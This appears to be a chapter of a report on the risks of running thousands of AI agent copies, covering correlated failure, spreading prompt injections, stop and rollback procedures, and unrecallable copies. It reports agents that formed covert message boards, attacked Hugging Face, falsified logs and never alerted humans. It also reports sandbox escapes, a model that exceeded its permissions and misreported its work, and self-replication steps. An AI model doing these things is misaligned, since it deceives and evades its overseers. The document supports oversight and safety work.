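Identical copies are also easier to correct. Once the chain understands why one copy misread "2 × 12", it can add a sentence to the instructions, test the new version on archived emails and give it to every copy by the evening. A thousand clerks would each need to read a memo, and some would forget it. But a bad correction would spread just as quickly, as the CrowdStrike file did, so the chain should roll out its corrections in stages too.

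Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, defend monoculture on similar grounds. (Raghavan also co-wrote the earlier, more critical paper.) Discrimination and other faults may be easier to find and remove when one algorithm makes every decision than when the faults arise from many algorithms interacting. They reject the common objection that a single hiring algorithm shuts more people out of work, since the number of jobs stays the same whoever gets them. They accept that several equally good algorithms contain more information than one. A company could combine those algorithms into a single system and keep the advantages of both approaches, but they aren't sure this is practical.

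*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) shows that the loss of overall welfare has an upper limit in one model of a hiring market, and finds no serious risk there. Both papers are mainly about who gets which job. Neither deals with a thousand agents sending wrong orders on the same morning, so they don't weaken the case for caution about that kind of failure.

### Using different models

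Long before language models existed, engineers tried to keep programs from failing together by having separate teams write the same program and letting the versions vote, hoping the teams would make different mistakes. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers write the same program independently, and the versions failed together far more often than chance would explain.

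In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents. Working from the original specification, which describes when to launch a missile interceptor, agents using various models wrote 48 usable programs in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together in 429 of a million random tests, compared with about 115 expected if the failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous passages in the specification.

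Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. So models can be useful together without being independent, but a company that assumes independence will overestimate the benefit. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a study in which combining models improved reliability less than half as much as independence would predict.

The company that makes a model is a poor guide to how differently the model fails. When Bhardwaj and colleagues replaced one of their two agents with another model, the agents' failures became clearly less linked. The odds ratio, which would be 1 if the agents failed independently, fell from about 780 to 131 with a model from the same company and to 107 with one from a different company. The difference between 131 and 107 could easily be chance, and both are still very far from 1.

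In a fact-checking experiment, *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) likewise found that a checker from another model family shared no fewer errors than one from the same family. A second stage tended to help more when its errors had differed more from those of the model it replaced. The combination with the least overlap in errors improved accuracy by 10 points, and the one with the most overlap by 3. That pattern comes from only six combinations.

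A second model adds work as well as provider fees, because it needs its own first wave, gates and instructions, and each provider will update its model on its own schedule. A weaker model can make the overall result worse, as the vote on Colombian law shows. A second model also gives attackers another target, and emails that fail against the first model may work against it.

Splitting the fleet between two models doesn't help much if the buyers still can't cope when one half fails. If 500 of the thousand copies with a shared cause ran on a second model that failed independently, the chance that all thousand fail would drop from 1% to 0.01% a day. But the chance that at least 500 fail would nearly double, to 2%, and the buyers could still cancel only fifty orders. The expected cost would fall from €4,750 a day to about €4,500. To benefit much more, the chain would need many small groups running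 different models, and the evidence suggests that it couldn't find that many models with separate faults.

The second model is more useful as a checker that compares each order the first model writes with the supplier's email before the order goes out. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) points out that different models still fail together when they all use the same faulty evidence, so the checker should read the original email and the price list itself. If it sees only the first agent's summary, it may miss an error such as "2 × 12" being changed to "two pieces".

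The chain can choose the checker by collecting every wrong order from its replays and testing each candidate model on all of them. It should pick the model that catches the most of these errors, even if another scores higher on general tests. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrates weaker models, especially those from its own company, because it marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer.

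Some of the best checks don't use a language model. Ordinary software can hold any order that is more than three times the previous one for the same item, without reading the emails that an agent might misread. A buyer can then review a random sample of the orders that pass. If the chain leaves a few hundred suppliers with human buyers for comparison, as it planned, it will also have people who still know how to place orders when all the copies get them wrong.

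## What appears only when many copies run at once

Copies of one agent share a model, so they can fail together even if they never affect each other. Copies that work side by side also exchange information, compete for the same resources and run into situations that other copies created. A copy working alone does none of this, so the chain's first 3,000 emails provide no evidence about these interactions.

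Many copies can drive up a price through orders that each look reasonable alone. Suppose fifty copies notice that packing tape is running low. Unless they can see each other's open orders, each may order a month's supply. The supplier sees a surge in demand and raises its price, and any copy that treats a rising price as a sign of shortage orders more.

Running a few copies reveals little about harmful clashes between copies, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of copies. Ten copies form 45 pairs, and a thousand form 499,500. If each pair has a one in 10,000 chance of a harmful clash on a given day, ten copies will average one clash about every 220 days, and a thousand will average about 50 a day.

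Other effects appear only above a certain number of copies. If a supplier's portal can handle 300 requests a minute and each copy sends one a minute, 300 copies cause no trouble but 400 may bring it down. A test with ten copies would not come near the limit.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in parallel on ExploitGym's software-attack problems. It withheld the exact number. OpenAI had intended to isolate the agents from one another, but Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 of them began leaving each other messages in an internal store of software packages. Between 8 and 13 July, these agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates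 AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research. OpenAI gave them six days on its premises.

The main message board began when an agent that had concluded its task was impossible asked for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. Impossible tasks were clearly part of the cause. OpenAI writes in its technical report that no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), but that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board.

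OpenAI's report also shows how long the company took to recognise the problem:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first known message for other agents in the software store |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert; staff trace it to agents using the store as a message board, but advise that the test can continue |
| 4 July | Heavy traffic from agents brings the store down |
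| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests after repairs |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that somebody has attacked it |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to discover that its own agents were probably responsible |

### Motive and coordination

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden text for any task. They held it back because they expected an automatic scorer to read their records and reject an answer obtained the wrong way. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked, and less to steal answers. But OpenAI wasn't running such a check, so the agents could have passed without attacking anyone.

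The evidence on motive comes from the agents' written reasoning. Among 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed interest in the scorer, 89 in solutions or other agents' records, and 21 in helping their peers. An AI model classified the reasoning, and the investigators had no time to check the results carefully. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions.

The agents organised themselves to a surprising degree. One inherited the notes of an earlier agent with the same task and sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active, and other agents passed its assignments on. Some agents risked their own tasks to run experiments whose results would help the rest. The agents also developed rules about who owned a piece of work and who could veto an action, and they began signing messages after one accidentally impersonated another.

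These rules often worked poorly. One agent announced a risky step and allowed about forty seconds for objections. Another wrongly predicted when the agents' machines would restart and persuaded others to speed up their plans. Still, Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability would probably have missed, even with a very long time. The group never found a general way to fool the scorer.

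Other agents' behaviour seems to have weakened any restraint the agents had. Of 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. One acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Refusals were rare, although one agent vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it thought this would manipulate a real person.

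The investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did. Some wrote that they saw no way to report what they had found. The chain should give every copy a simple way to alert a named employee, but it shouldn't count on copies to report one another.

### What the investigation left open

OpenAI set the period that the investigators could examine, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. The investigators did not look into how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They also couldn't establish why many agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and nobody knows how far the attack would have gone if they hadn't.

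The records were not fully reliable. Agents had falsified entries in about 7% of those examined, apparently as small tests, and more skilful tampering might have escaped notice. Most of the roughly 1,300 records were too long for people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse them. They didn't catch it lying, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed if it had.

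OpenAI attributes the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, a persistent model, and messages that drew other agents away from their goals. One investigator, giving a personal view in a Planned Obsolescence post, called it "a major warning shot". Both descriptions may be right, but the conditions behind the incident are ordinary, since any large fleet will have some tasks it can't finish and some service that many copies share.

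Training was also part of the cause. OpenAI had trained the main model to persist and to collaborate, and found that serious unauthorised communication rose during one of the training runs that contributed to that model. But the number of agents still mattered, because a message is useless until another agent finds it, and a large fleet needs only one agent to start. If one agent in 5,000 would set up a message board, a first wave of ten has a 0.2% chance of including such an agent, while a fleet of 20,000 has a 98% chance. The other agents can then join without having had the idea themselves.

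### Would OpenAI's production safeguards have worked?

OpenAI ran these agents without the safeguards it uses in its products, and says those safeguards would have identified the incident as unsafe. As evidence, it reports that its cybersecurity filters flag the kind of work ExploitGym requires. It also reports that, in preliminary experiments, the instructions and software surrounding its programming agent reduced attacks on out-of-scope systems by more than 99%, and that an automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record it tested.

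This is decent evidence that an ordinary customer's agent is much less likely to start such an attack. Wijk and colleagues didn't assess the safeguards, but they too think the filters would probably have blocked many of the actions. However, OpenAI designed the experiments after the event and has published few details. A hundredfold reduction for each agent also doesn't guarantee the same reduction for the group. If 1,000 of 20,000 agents (5%) would otherwise have gone out of bounds, ten still would, and it takes only one to start a message board.

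Detection also prevents harm only if someone acts on it. The security tool detected something on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, but staff let the test continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such signs. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That would have been early enough if the team had understood the alert and had the authority to stop the agents.

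### Experiments with groups of agents

Researchers had warned about this gap in testing. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, pointed out that developers test AI systems in isolation although the systems will soon interact. They distinguish three ways in which groups can fail:

- Miscoordination: agents with the same goal get in each other's way, like the copies that all order packing tape.
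- Conflict: agents with different goals fail to cooperate. Copies working for two of the chain's departments might outbid each other for the same stock.
- Collusion: agents cooperate where people want them to compete. The agents of two suppliers might keep their prices high together, for example.

The Hugging Face incident doesn't fit any of these neatly. The agents cooperated, often well, but OpenAI had wanted them to work separately. The incident is much closer to another risk Hammond and colleagues warn about, that a group can acquire abilities or goals that none of its members has.

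Anthropic has begun testing groups of agents directly. According to the outside summary *Notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*, it gave 45 agents a forum to communicate. Groups did far better on work that divides easily into separate pieces, and the agents tended neither to treat one another as peers with their own goals nor to form a clear hierarchy. OpenAI's agents did both to some extent, so the model and the setting evidently matter a great deal. A test with 45 agents can't establish how 5,000 will behave, and Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports "a lot of uncertainty" about what such interactions look like at scale.

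Experts disagree about how easily people could control such groups. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one respondent expects that people will lose track of millions of interacting agents. Another argues that proper controls on deployed systems can mitigate coordinated cyberattacks.

### Instructions that spread

A prompt injection can spread if an agent that follows it also passes it on. One copy might summarise a malicious email in a shared notes file, and every copy that reads the file then sees the same instruction. The instruction now seems to come from a colleague, which may make it more persuasive.

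Whether the instruction spreads depends on the size of the fleet as well as on the model. If k other copies read what one copy writes, and each has a chance q of obeying the instruction and repeating it, each affected copy affects on average

R = k × q

others. Epidemiologists use the same quantity for diseases. An outbreak usually dies out if R is below 1 and can grow if it is above 1. Suppose q is 1%. In a fleet of ten, where each copy's notes reach the other nine, R is 0.09. In a fleet of a thousand with one shared file, R is about 10. The model is equally resistant in both fleets, but only the larger one can have an epidemic.

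The chain can keep R low by dividing the fleet into groups that don't read each other's notes. With 50 copies in a group, R is 0.49, and one affected copy leads to about two affected copies, including itself. The chain should choose the group size cautiously because it doesn't know q exactly. By the zero-failure bound, q could still be as high as 1% after 300 test injections without a success.

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026 and claimed 1.5 million registered agents within 72 hours, according to *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026). The site was closely tied to OpenClaw, a personal AI assistant, and agents were scheduled to visit about every four hours. If one agent followed an instruction on its visit and passed it to two others, and each of those did the same on its next visit, the tenth round would add about a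 thousand agents, about 40 hours after the first agent's visit.

How much the agents influenced each other is less clear. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026), a study of risky instructions on the site, uses an archive of 14,490 agents, less than 1% of the number that Moltbook claimed. The archive has 39,026 posts but only 5,712 comments, so at least 33,000 posts have no archived comment. The study treats every post as the work of an autonomous agent, which is doubtful because the security firm Wiz found a serious hole in the site and described Moltbook as a network that "any human can control" (cited in *Form Without Function*, 2026). Although Moltbook is good evidence that people will quickly connect agents to a common channel, we can't learn much from it about what the agents then do by themselves.

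### How much happens before anyone can stop it

The number of actions that a fleet takes before it halts is

copies × actions per minute × minutes to detect and stop

| | 50 copies | 5,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Actions in 30 minutes, at 10 a minute per copy | 15,000 | 1.5 million |
| Time for one person to check them, at 10 seconds each | 5 working days | About two years |

Pausing the copies would probably take longer than 30 minutes. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI set a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something worrying. In the most serious cases, staff then have up to another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they should pause the activity. In that full hour, 5,000 copies each taking ten actions a minute would take three million actions. In July, the alert that led OpenAI to its agents came eight days after the break-in.

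A larger fleet reveals a frequent fault sooner. Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful and the monitor catches one harmful action in twenty. On average, the first alarm comes with the twentieth harmful action, whether the fleet has 50 copies or 5,000. If it then takes 30 minutes to stop the fleet, 50 copies will take 15 more harmful actions in that time, and 5,000 copies will take 1,500. For the larger fleet, doubling the monitor's sensitivity would prevent about ten harmful actions, while halving the response time would prevent 750.

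Reviewing the actions afterwards is slow even with help from AI. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 of computing credits in their six days. Their AI assistants produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the researchers still expect it to contain errors they didn't catch.

People outside the project have even less capacity. Suppose 5,000 copies each find one possible bug a day in the same open-source software and report it to the volunteers who maintain it. At fifteen minutes per report, the maintainers would need 156 working days to read one day's reports. Even if every report is correct, an urgent one may sit unread for months. The maintainer who refused malicious code from an agent in AISI's test was dealing with one determined contributor. A tired volunteer with thousands of contributions waiting might have accepted it.

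Limits on each copy don't protect recipients from being overwhelmed, because forty copies can each send a small supplier one polite question. The fleet's owner should therefore cap the number of messages that the whole fleet may send to each recipient. For open-source projects, the owner should ask the maintainers how many reports they can handle, and have people check and merge the reports before sending them.

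### Staging the number of copies

The chain can use the same calculation to decide how many copies may run. Each copy does 100 tasks in an eight-hour day, or 12.5 an hour. If the staff can recheck 500 tasks, the fleet must stop before it has done more than 500 with the fault.

| Copies | Longest time the chain can take to notice a fault and stop |
|---|---|
| 10 | 4 hours |
| 30 | 80 minutes |
| 100 | 24 minutes |
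| 300 | 8 minutes |
| 1,000 | 2 minutes 24 seconds |

Before each increase, the chain should run a drill to measure how long its employees take to stop every copy. One employee plants a harmless fault without warning the others and times them. If they take forty minutes, the fleet stays at 30 copies until the chain improves its response.

No person can reliably read an alarm, understand it and act within 2 minutes and 24 seconds. For a thousand copies, the chain needs either software that stops them all automatically or a one-hour hold on every outgoing email and order. With the hold, staff who discover a fault can cancel whatever is still waiting. Suppliers get their answers an hour later, which matters little for routine questions.

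The fleet's spending limit of €20,000 a day also helps, because it works even if nobody notices the fault. But at €100 per order it allows only 200 orders a day, so the chain will have to raise it as the fleet grows. Every increase raises the largest possible loss and should go through the gate together with the extra copies.

The chain also has to test each larger group as a group, in a disconnected copy of its systems:

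- It gives several copies the same shortage and checks whether they order twice.
- It plants a harmless instruction in one copy's notes and counts how many other copies follow it.
- It assigns a task that nobody can finish, such as ordering a discontinued part, and checks whether the copies report the problem or look for a way around it.
- It replays the busiest hour of the year at full speed and watches which systems slow down.

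The chain should survey shared channels separately, checking every system for places where one copy could leave something that another could read. These may include file names, the drafts folder and the remarks box in a supplier's portal, as well as the official notes. OpenAI's agents used a store meant for software packages, which many of them could reach with the same login. The chain should give each group its own storage and login, close the channels it doesn't need and monitor the rest.

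The chain also has to allow for invoice disputes that arrive a month late. If it tripled the fleet every week, the fleet would be 81 times as large by the time the first dispute arrived. When the chain moves from 100 copies to 300, it can run the extra 200 for one hour a day at first, with the IT department watching. Any subagents count towards the 300, since they use the same systems and write to the same suppliers.

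## Pausing, rolling back and recalling copies

The retail chain's drill measures how quickly its employees can stop every copy. The chain also has to decide who may order a stop, what else has to happen, and when the copies may restart. It should write these decisions down before the first wave, as with the gate's criteria, because nobody has time to work them out during an incident.

### The stopping procedure

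1. An event on a written list occurs, such as a copy attempting a forbidden action, more than twenty wrong orders in an hour, or a monitor failing for five minutes.
2. Any employee on duty stops the fleet, without asking a manager.
3. The IT department blocks outgoing mail and new orders, then stops the copies.
4. It cancels every login that the copies could have used.
5. It saves the logs, the copies' notes and any messages still in the outbox before anyone repairs anything.
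6. An employee informs the suppliers and anyone else affected.
7. The finance director allows a restart once the chain has found the cause, repaired it and tested the repair.

The events on the list have to be specific. OpenAI has promised to slow or stop work on systems it finds itself "unable to sufficiently safeguard". That is a sensible policy, but an employee on night duty can't use it to decide whether to act on a particular alert.

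Stopping the fleet should be much easier than restarting it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of internal leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. This process suits a release, which can wait a week. For urgent alerts, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) makes a pause the default if staff are still in doubt after 30 minutes. The chain should adopt the same default and never blame an employee for a stop that proves unnecessary.

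A halt reaches only the copies that the chain knows about. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Details Controls to Restrict AI Agents During Tasks* (2026), Microsoft is expanding its discovery system to 60 types of local agents, including Claude Code and Codex. The system relies on observed activity, so it may miss a copy that somebody has installed but not yet used. That copy could start work after the chain believes it has stopped them all.

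One solution is to give each copy a login that expires after a few minutes unless a central server renews it. To halt the fleet, the IT department stops the renewals, and even a forgotten copy loses its access. With a thousand copies, the login would have to expire within the 2 minutes and 24 seconds that the chain can allow. But a three-minute server fault would then needlessly stop the whole fleet.

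Some actions continue after the agent stops, such as an email scheduled for the next morning or a standing order with a supplier. The log should list these so that someone can cancel them. Other tasks will be half finished. If a copy has promised a supplier an order but hasn't placed it, a buyer has to find out and decide what to do.

Cancelling the chain's own logins may not be enough, because an agent may also have found keys that belong to someone else. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI's agents found developer keys (codes that let a program request data) in an incident involving the US Department of Education. Only the owner of such keys can cancel them, so the chain has to tell the owner immediately.

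OpenAI made two other mistakes in its first response to its agents' message board. On 5 July, its security team blocked one way for the agents to gain wider permissions, removed exposed credentials, and later rebuilt the software store. The rebuild happened to clear the message board. The chain should copy a system before rebuilding it, because rebuilding may destroy the best record of what the agents were doing. OpenAI also resumed the tests without dealing with the impossible tasks, and the agents soon had a new board.

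### Stopping only part of the work

A complete halt is expensive, so employees may wait too long before ordering one. The controls Microsoft described in October include smaller steps, such as removing an agent's permission to change data during a task while letting it continue reading, or requiring a person to approve an important action. At the highest levels of risk, a company could isolate or stop the agent. Microsoft plans to reassess the risk continually, using the agent's activity and signals from logins, devices, data and networks.

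A stop is worthwhile if

chance that the alarm is real × harm prevented per hour > cost of stopping per hour

If a thousand copies each handle 100 emails a day and save a minute per email, they save the chain about €6,250 an hour. Suppose a real fault would cause 100 wrong orders an hour at €500 each, or €50,000 an hour. Stopping the fleet is then worthwhile if the alarm has more than a 12.5% chance of being real. If withdrawing only the permission to place orders would prevent the same harm at a tenth of the cost, a chance above 1.25% is enough. Employees can therefore take the smaller step on much weaker evidence.

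The measure has to fit the suspected harm. Taking away a copy's permission to place orders doesn't stop it from revealing one supplier's price to another. To prevent that, the chain has to block the copy's outgoing mail or its access to prices.

When one copy leaks a price, the chain should restrict all the copies, because they probably share the fault. If it suspected a human clerk of leaking prices, it would suspend only that clerk.

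### What a rollback leaves behind

Rollback means returning to an earlier version or a lower permission tier. If an update makes an app crash, the developer can usually fix it by restoring the old version. The chain can restore an agent's old version just as quickly, but that doesn't undo what the new version did while it was running.

| What the faulty version did | What remains after the rollback |
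|---|---|
| Placed a wrong order | The order, which a buyer can cancel free of charge until dispatch |
| Sent a wrong delivery date | A supplier that may already have rescheduled its lorry |
| Revealed a competitor's price | A supplier that knows the price |
| Saved a false note | Nothing, if the chain restores notes from before the error, but it also loses the correct notes saved since |
| Published text or code | Every copy that other people have made |

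In another incident Condon describes, OpenAI's agents found public information from the US Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet, although nobody had told them to. If the information had been confidential, restoring an older model wouldn't have removed it from the other site. Closing a submission also didn't contain OpenAI's leaked training method, because other contestants had already built on it.

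The chain also has to choose which date to restore the notes to. If a fraudster planted an instruction on 3 March and the chain discovered it on the 20th, a backup from the 19th would still contain it. The log should show when the instruction first appeared.

Rolling back to an old version restores its weaknesses, including any that the update was meant to fix. The provider may also have withdrawn the old model. The chain should ask the provider how long each version will remain available, and should regularly test the previous version on recent emails in the disconnected copy of its systems.

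After a mistake that affects many suppliers, a person should write the correction and ordinary software should send it. If the faulty agents write the corrections, they may repeat the error.

A fix also helps only the people who receive it. The source code of Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, has contained the fix for one dangerous flaw since February 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Nobody knew then that the flaw was a security risk, and Brotli's developers didn't release a new version until OpenAI reported it months later. If franchise shops run their own copies of the purchasing agent, the chain has to check that each shop has installed a fix.

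### When people depend on the fleet

During the first wave, stopping the agent disrupts little, because the two buyers can do its work. A thousand copies handle 100,000 emails a day. If the chain has kept forty buyers, and each answers one email a minute for eight hours, they can handle 19,200 a day, fewer than one in five. As the fleet grows, stopping a fault quickly becomes more urgent, but managers also become more reluctant to pause the agents.

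The chain needs a fallback that its remaining staff can manage. They might answer emails about missing food deliveries first and leave invoice questions for later. Ordinary software could repeat the previous week's orders for basic goods, and an automatic reply could tell suppliers to expect a delay.

The chain should rehearse this by switching off the copies in one region for a working day every few months. The buyers may discover that their passwords for the suppliers' portals have expired, or that nobody remembers which supplier counts screws in boxes. If the region can't get through the day, the chain shouldn't add more copies until it can. One day is a mild test, since OpenAI's training pauses lasted much longer.

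The provider can also end the service. In August 2026, OpenAI told SpaceX that it planned to stop supplying models to the coding tool Cursor (since renamed Grok Build), because it doubted whether SpaceX would follow its terms of service. It proposed a cut-off on 12 November, temporarily extended access, then agreed in December to continue, according to *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). Cursor had more than ten weeks to prepare, but a provider that stops a model for safety reasons may give no notice.

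### How stopping worked in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped parts of their own work in 2026.

| What stopped | Trigger | Delay | Condition for restarting | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training of models meant for release, summer | The Hugging Face attack and early evidence of Astra's abilities | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Better isolation and monitoring, and more evidence of alignment | Largest run restarted on 28 August; some small runs still on hold on 1 September |
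| OpenAI's training and internal use of its most capable models, September | A research model gained limited internet access | 11 days | Confidence in additional safeguards | Both resumed on 1 October, without internet access |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Poor results in internal tests | No release | OpenAI's standards for staying within permissions and reporting work | GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November instead |
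| Anthropic's external cybersecurity tests and some higher-risk training, summer | Claude's break-ins at real organisations | Several weeks | Stricter rules for tests | Tighter test rules in November |
| Anthropic's pre-training of its next flagship model, November | A higher safety standard that the company didn't yet meet | At least six weeks | Enough progress on safety by January | Still on hold in early December |

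OpenAI's summer pause was selective. Right after the attack, the company stopped its frontier models from working in research clusters on anything that could run code or reach the internet. It soon restored a restricted way to run code, then checked each piece of work separately. On 7 August, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, because the model might have critical cyber abilities, as Axios reports in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI put safety and alignment research first in line to move to the better-protected systems, which was sensible because a developer needs that research to end a pause.

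Even a selective pause is expensive. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers. Experts quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) put the computing cost of investigating the attack at $4 million to $15 million. Work on customer products continued, so the pause doesn't show what it would cost to stop a service that people use.

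Condon linked the September pause to the agents on government websites because OpenAI announced it within hours of disclosing those incidents. In October, OpenAI said the trigger was instead a research model that had used a configuration error to get limited internet access. Before restarting, the company had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to the statement quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems.

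This was a much better basis for restarting than the repairs in July, because OpenAI had attacked its own defences first. But OpenAI judged the results itself. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported several other weaknesses found in a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't verified this.

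Outsiders may be able to check more in future. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent groups to examine its models and safeguards during training and internal use, as the blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask one of the four, Apollo Research, to leave confidential information out of its published reports, but it may not ask for a finding to be left out simply because it is unfavourable. Thezvi argues that the arrangement falls short of Sam Altman's earlier pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

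OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it sometimes exceeded its permissions and didn't always report accurately what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Shelving it was relatively easy because no customer depended on the model yet. OpenAI planned to keep the underlying model and train it further, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*.

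Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later. According to the system card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model did about as well as the original GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. Inaccurate reporting was one of OpenAI's two reasons for holding back GPT-6.1. The new model may still be much better than GPT-6.1, but without a numerical threshold, outsiders can't tell whether it met the standard or OpenAI relaxed it.

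Anthropic reported on 31 August that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused higher-risk training environments. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) adds that in November Anthropic described stricter evaluation rules, including a temporary suspension of some tests with internet access. Exame gives no end date for the suspension.

Anthropic's later delay is unusual because no incident caused it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November that the company had postponed pre-training from November to January. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller internal research continues and that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with progress by January. Postponing training is cheaper than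 interrupting it, and there is no new model to contain yet.

None of these stops involved withdrawing a model that customers were already using. They show that a laboratory can interrupt its own training and testing, but they don't show how well a company could recall thousands of agents from its customers' systems.

### Copies that nobody can recall

OpenAI and Anthropic could stop this work because they controlled the models and the systems the models ran on. A developer gives up that control when it publishes a model's weights, and Stability AI lost it when Stable Diffusion leaked. Without that control, a developer can't stop, correct or even count other people's copies. People can also fine-tune their copies, meaning train them further, so that they no longer tend to refuse dangerous requests.

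For this reason, OpenAI imitated an attacker when it assessed gpt-oss-120b, a model with published weights. It fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology, chemistry and cyberattacks. OpenAI's advisory group concluded that the model still didn't reach the level OpenAI calls High in those areas. This test provides much better evidence than one run with the model's refusals intact. But someone may later find a better method of fine-tuning, and OpenAI couldn't then withdraw the model.

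There are good arguments for publishing weights anyway. A hospital can run the model on its own computers, so patient records never leave the building, and independent researchers can study how the model works. Users can also keep the model if the developer ends service, whereas Cursor had to rely on OpenAI changing its mind. Publishing weights also solves one problem of staged rollout, because no provider can replace the model overnight and cast doubt on its track record. However, nobody can stop all the copies, though the hospital can stop the ones it runs.

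If a model could do little harm even after fine-tuning, these benefits can easily outweigh losing the ability to recall it. The case for release is much weaker for a model that can attack well-protected systems without help. Withholding a model also achieves little if people can already download an equally dangerous one.

Someone who steals a model's weights can release the model without the developer's consent, and a developer that doesn't notice the theft won't know to warn anyone. UA.News reports that Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated computing clusters to make their weights harder to steal. This protection has to be in place when training begins, because the weights exist long before the developer decides whether to release the model.

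An agent might also start copies of itself. If it runs them through a provider's service, perhaps with a stolen login, the provider can still close the account. But if it copies its weights to computers outside the developer's control, the developer loses control of those copies, just as it would if someone stole the weights. To do this, the agent would have to get access to the weights, move them out, obtain powerful computers and keep the copies running.

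In April 2025, AISI tested these abilities separately with a set of tasks called RepliBench. Models could rent cloud computers and copy weights out of systems with simple protections, but they struggled to pass identity checks and keep copies running reliably. AISI concluded that the models it tested were not yet a credible threat. The best performer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, is now several generations old.

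Newer agents can do some of the steps, since OpenAI's agents escaped from sandboxes and reached the internet in the autumn exercise. OpenAI says it found no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors. Neither result shows that an agent could complete the whole sequence against defenders. In real conditions, the defenders might notice a huge file leaving the network, and the agent would have to pay for its computers. But a real agent might also have weeks to try, and other agents to help it.

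### Decisions that come first

Before each step that nobody can reverse, someone has to settle the questions that will be too late afterwards.

| Step | What to decide beforehand |
|---|---|
| An agent sends its first email without approval | Who can stop it, how long mail waits in the outbox, and whom to tell about an error |
| The chain lets its experienced buyers go | Whether the remaining staff can work for a week without the fleet |
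| An agent gets internet access and permission to start copies | How many copies it may start, and which accounts the owner can close to stop them |
| A developer begins training a dangerous model | Who can reach the weights, and how anyone would notice a theft |
| A developer publishes the weights | What the worst user could do with them after fine-tuning, and whether the benefits justify that risk for as long as the model is useful |

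A developer that plans to publish a model's weights can first offer the model as a hosted service and learn from how people use it while the developer can still stop every copy. But customers of a hosted service usually can't alter the model freely, so their behaviour is weak evidence about what people will do with the weights. The developer has to test altered versions itself before publishing.
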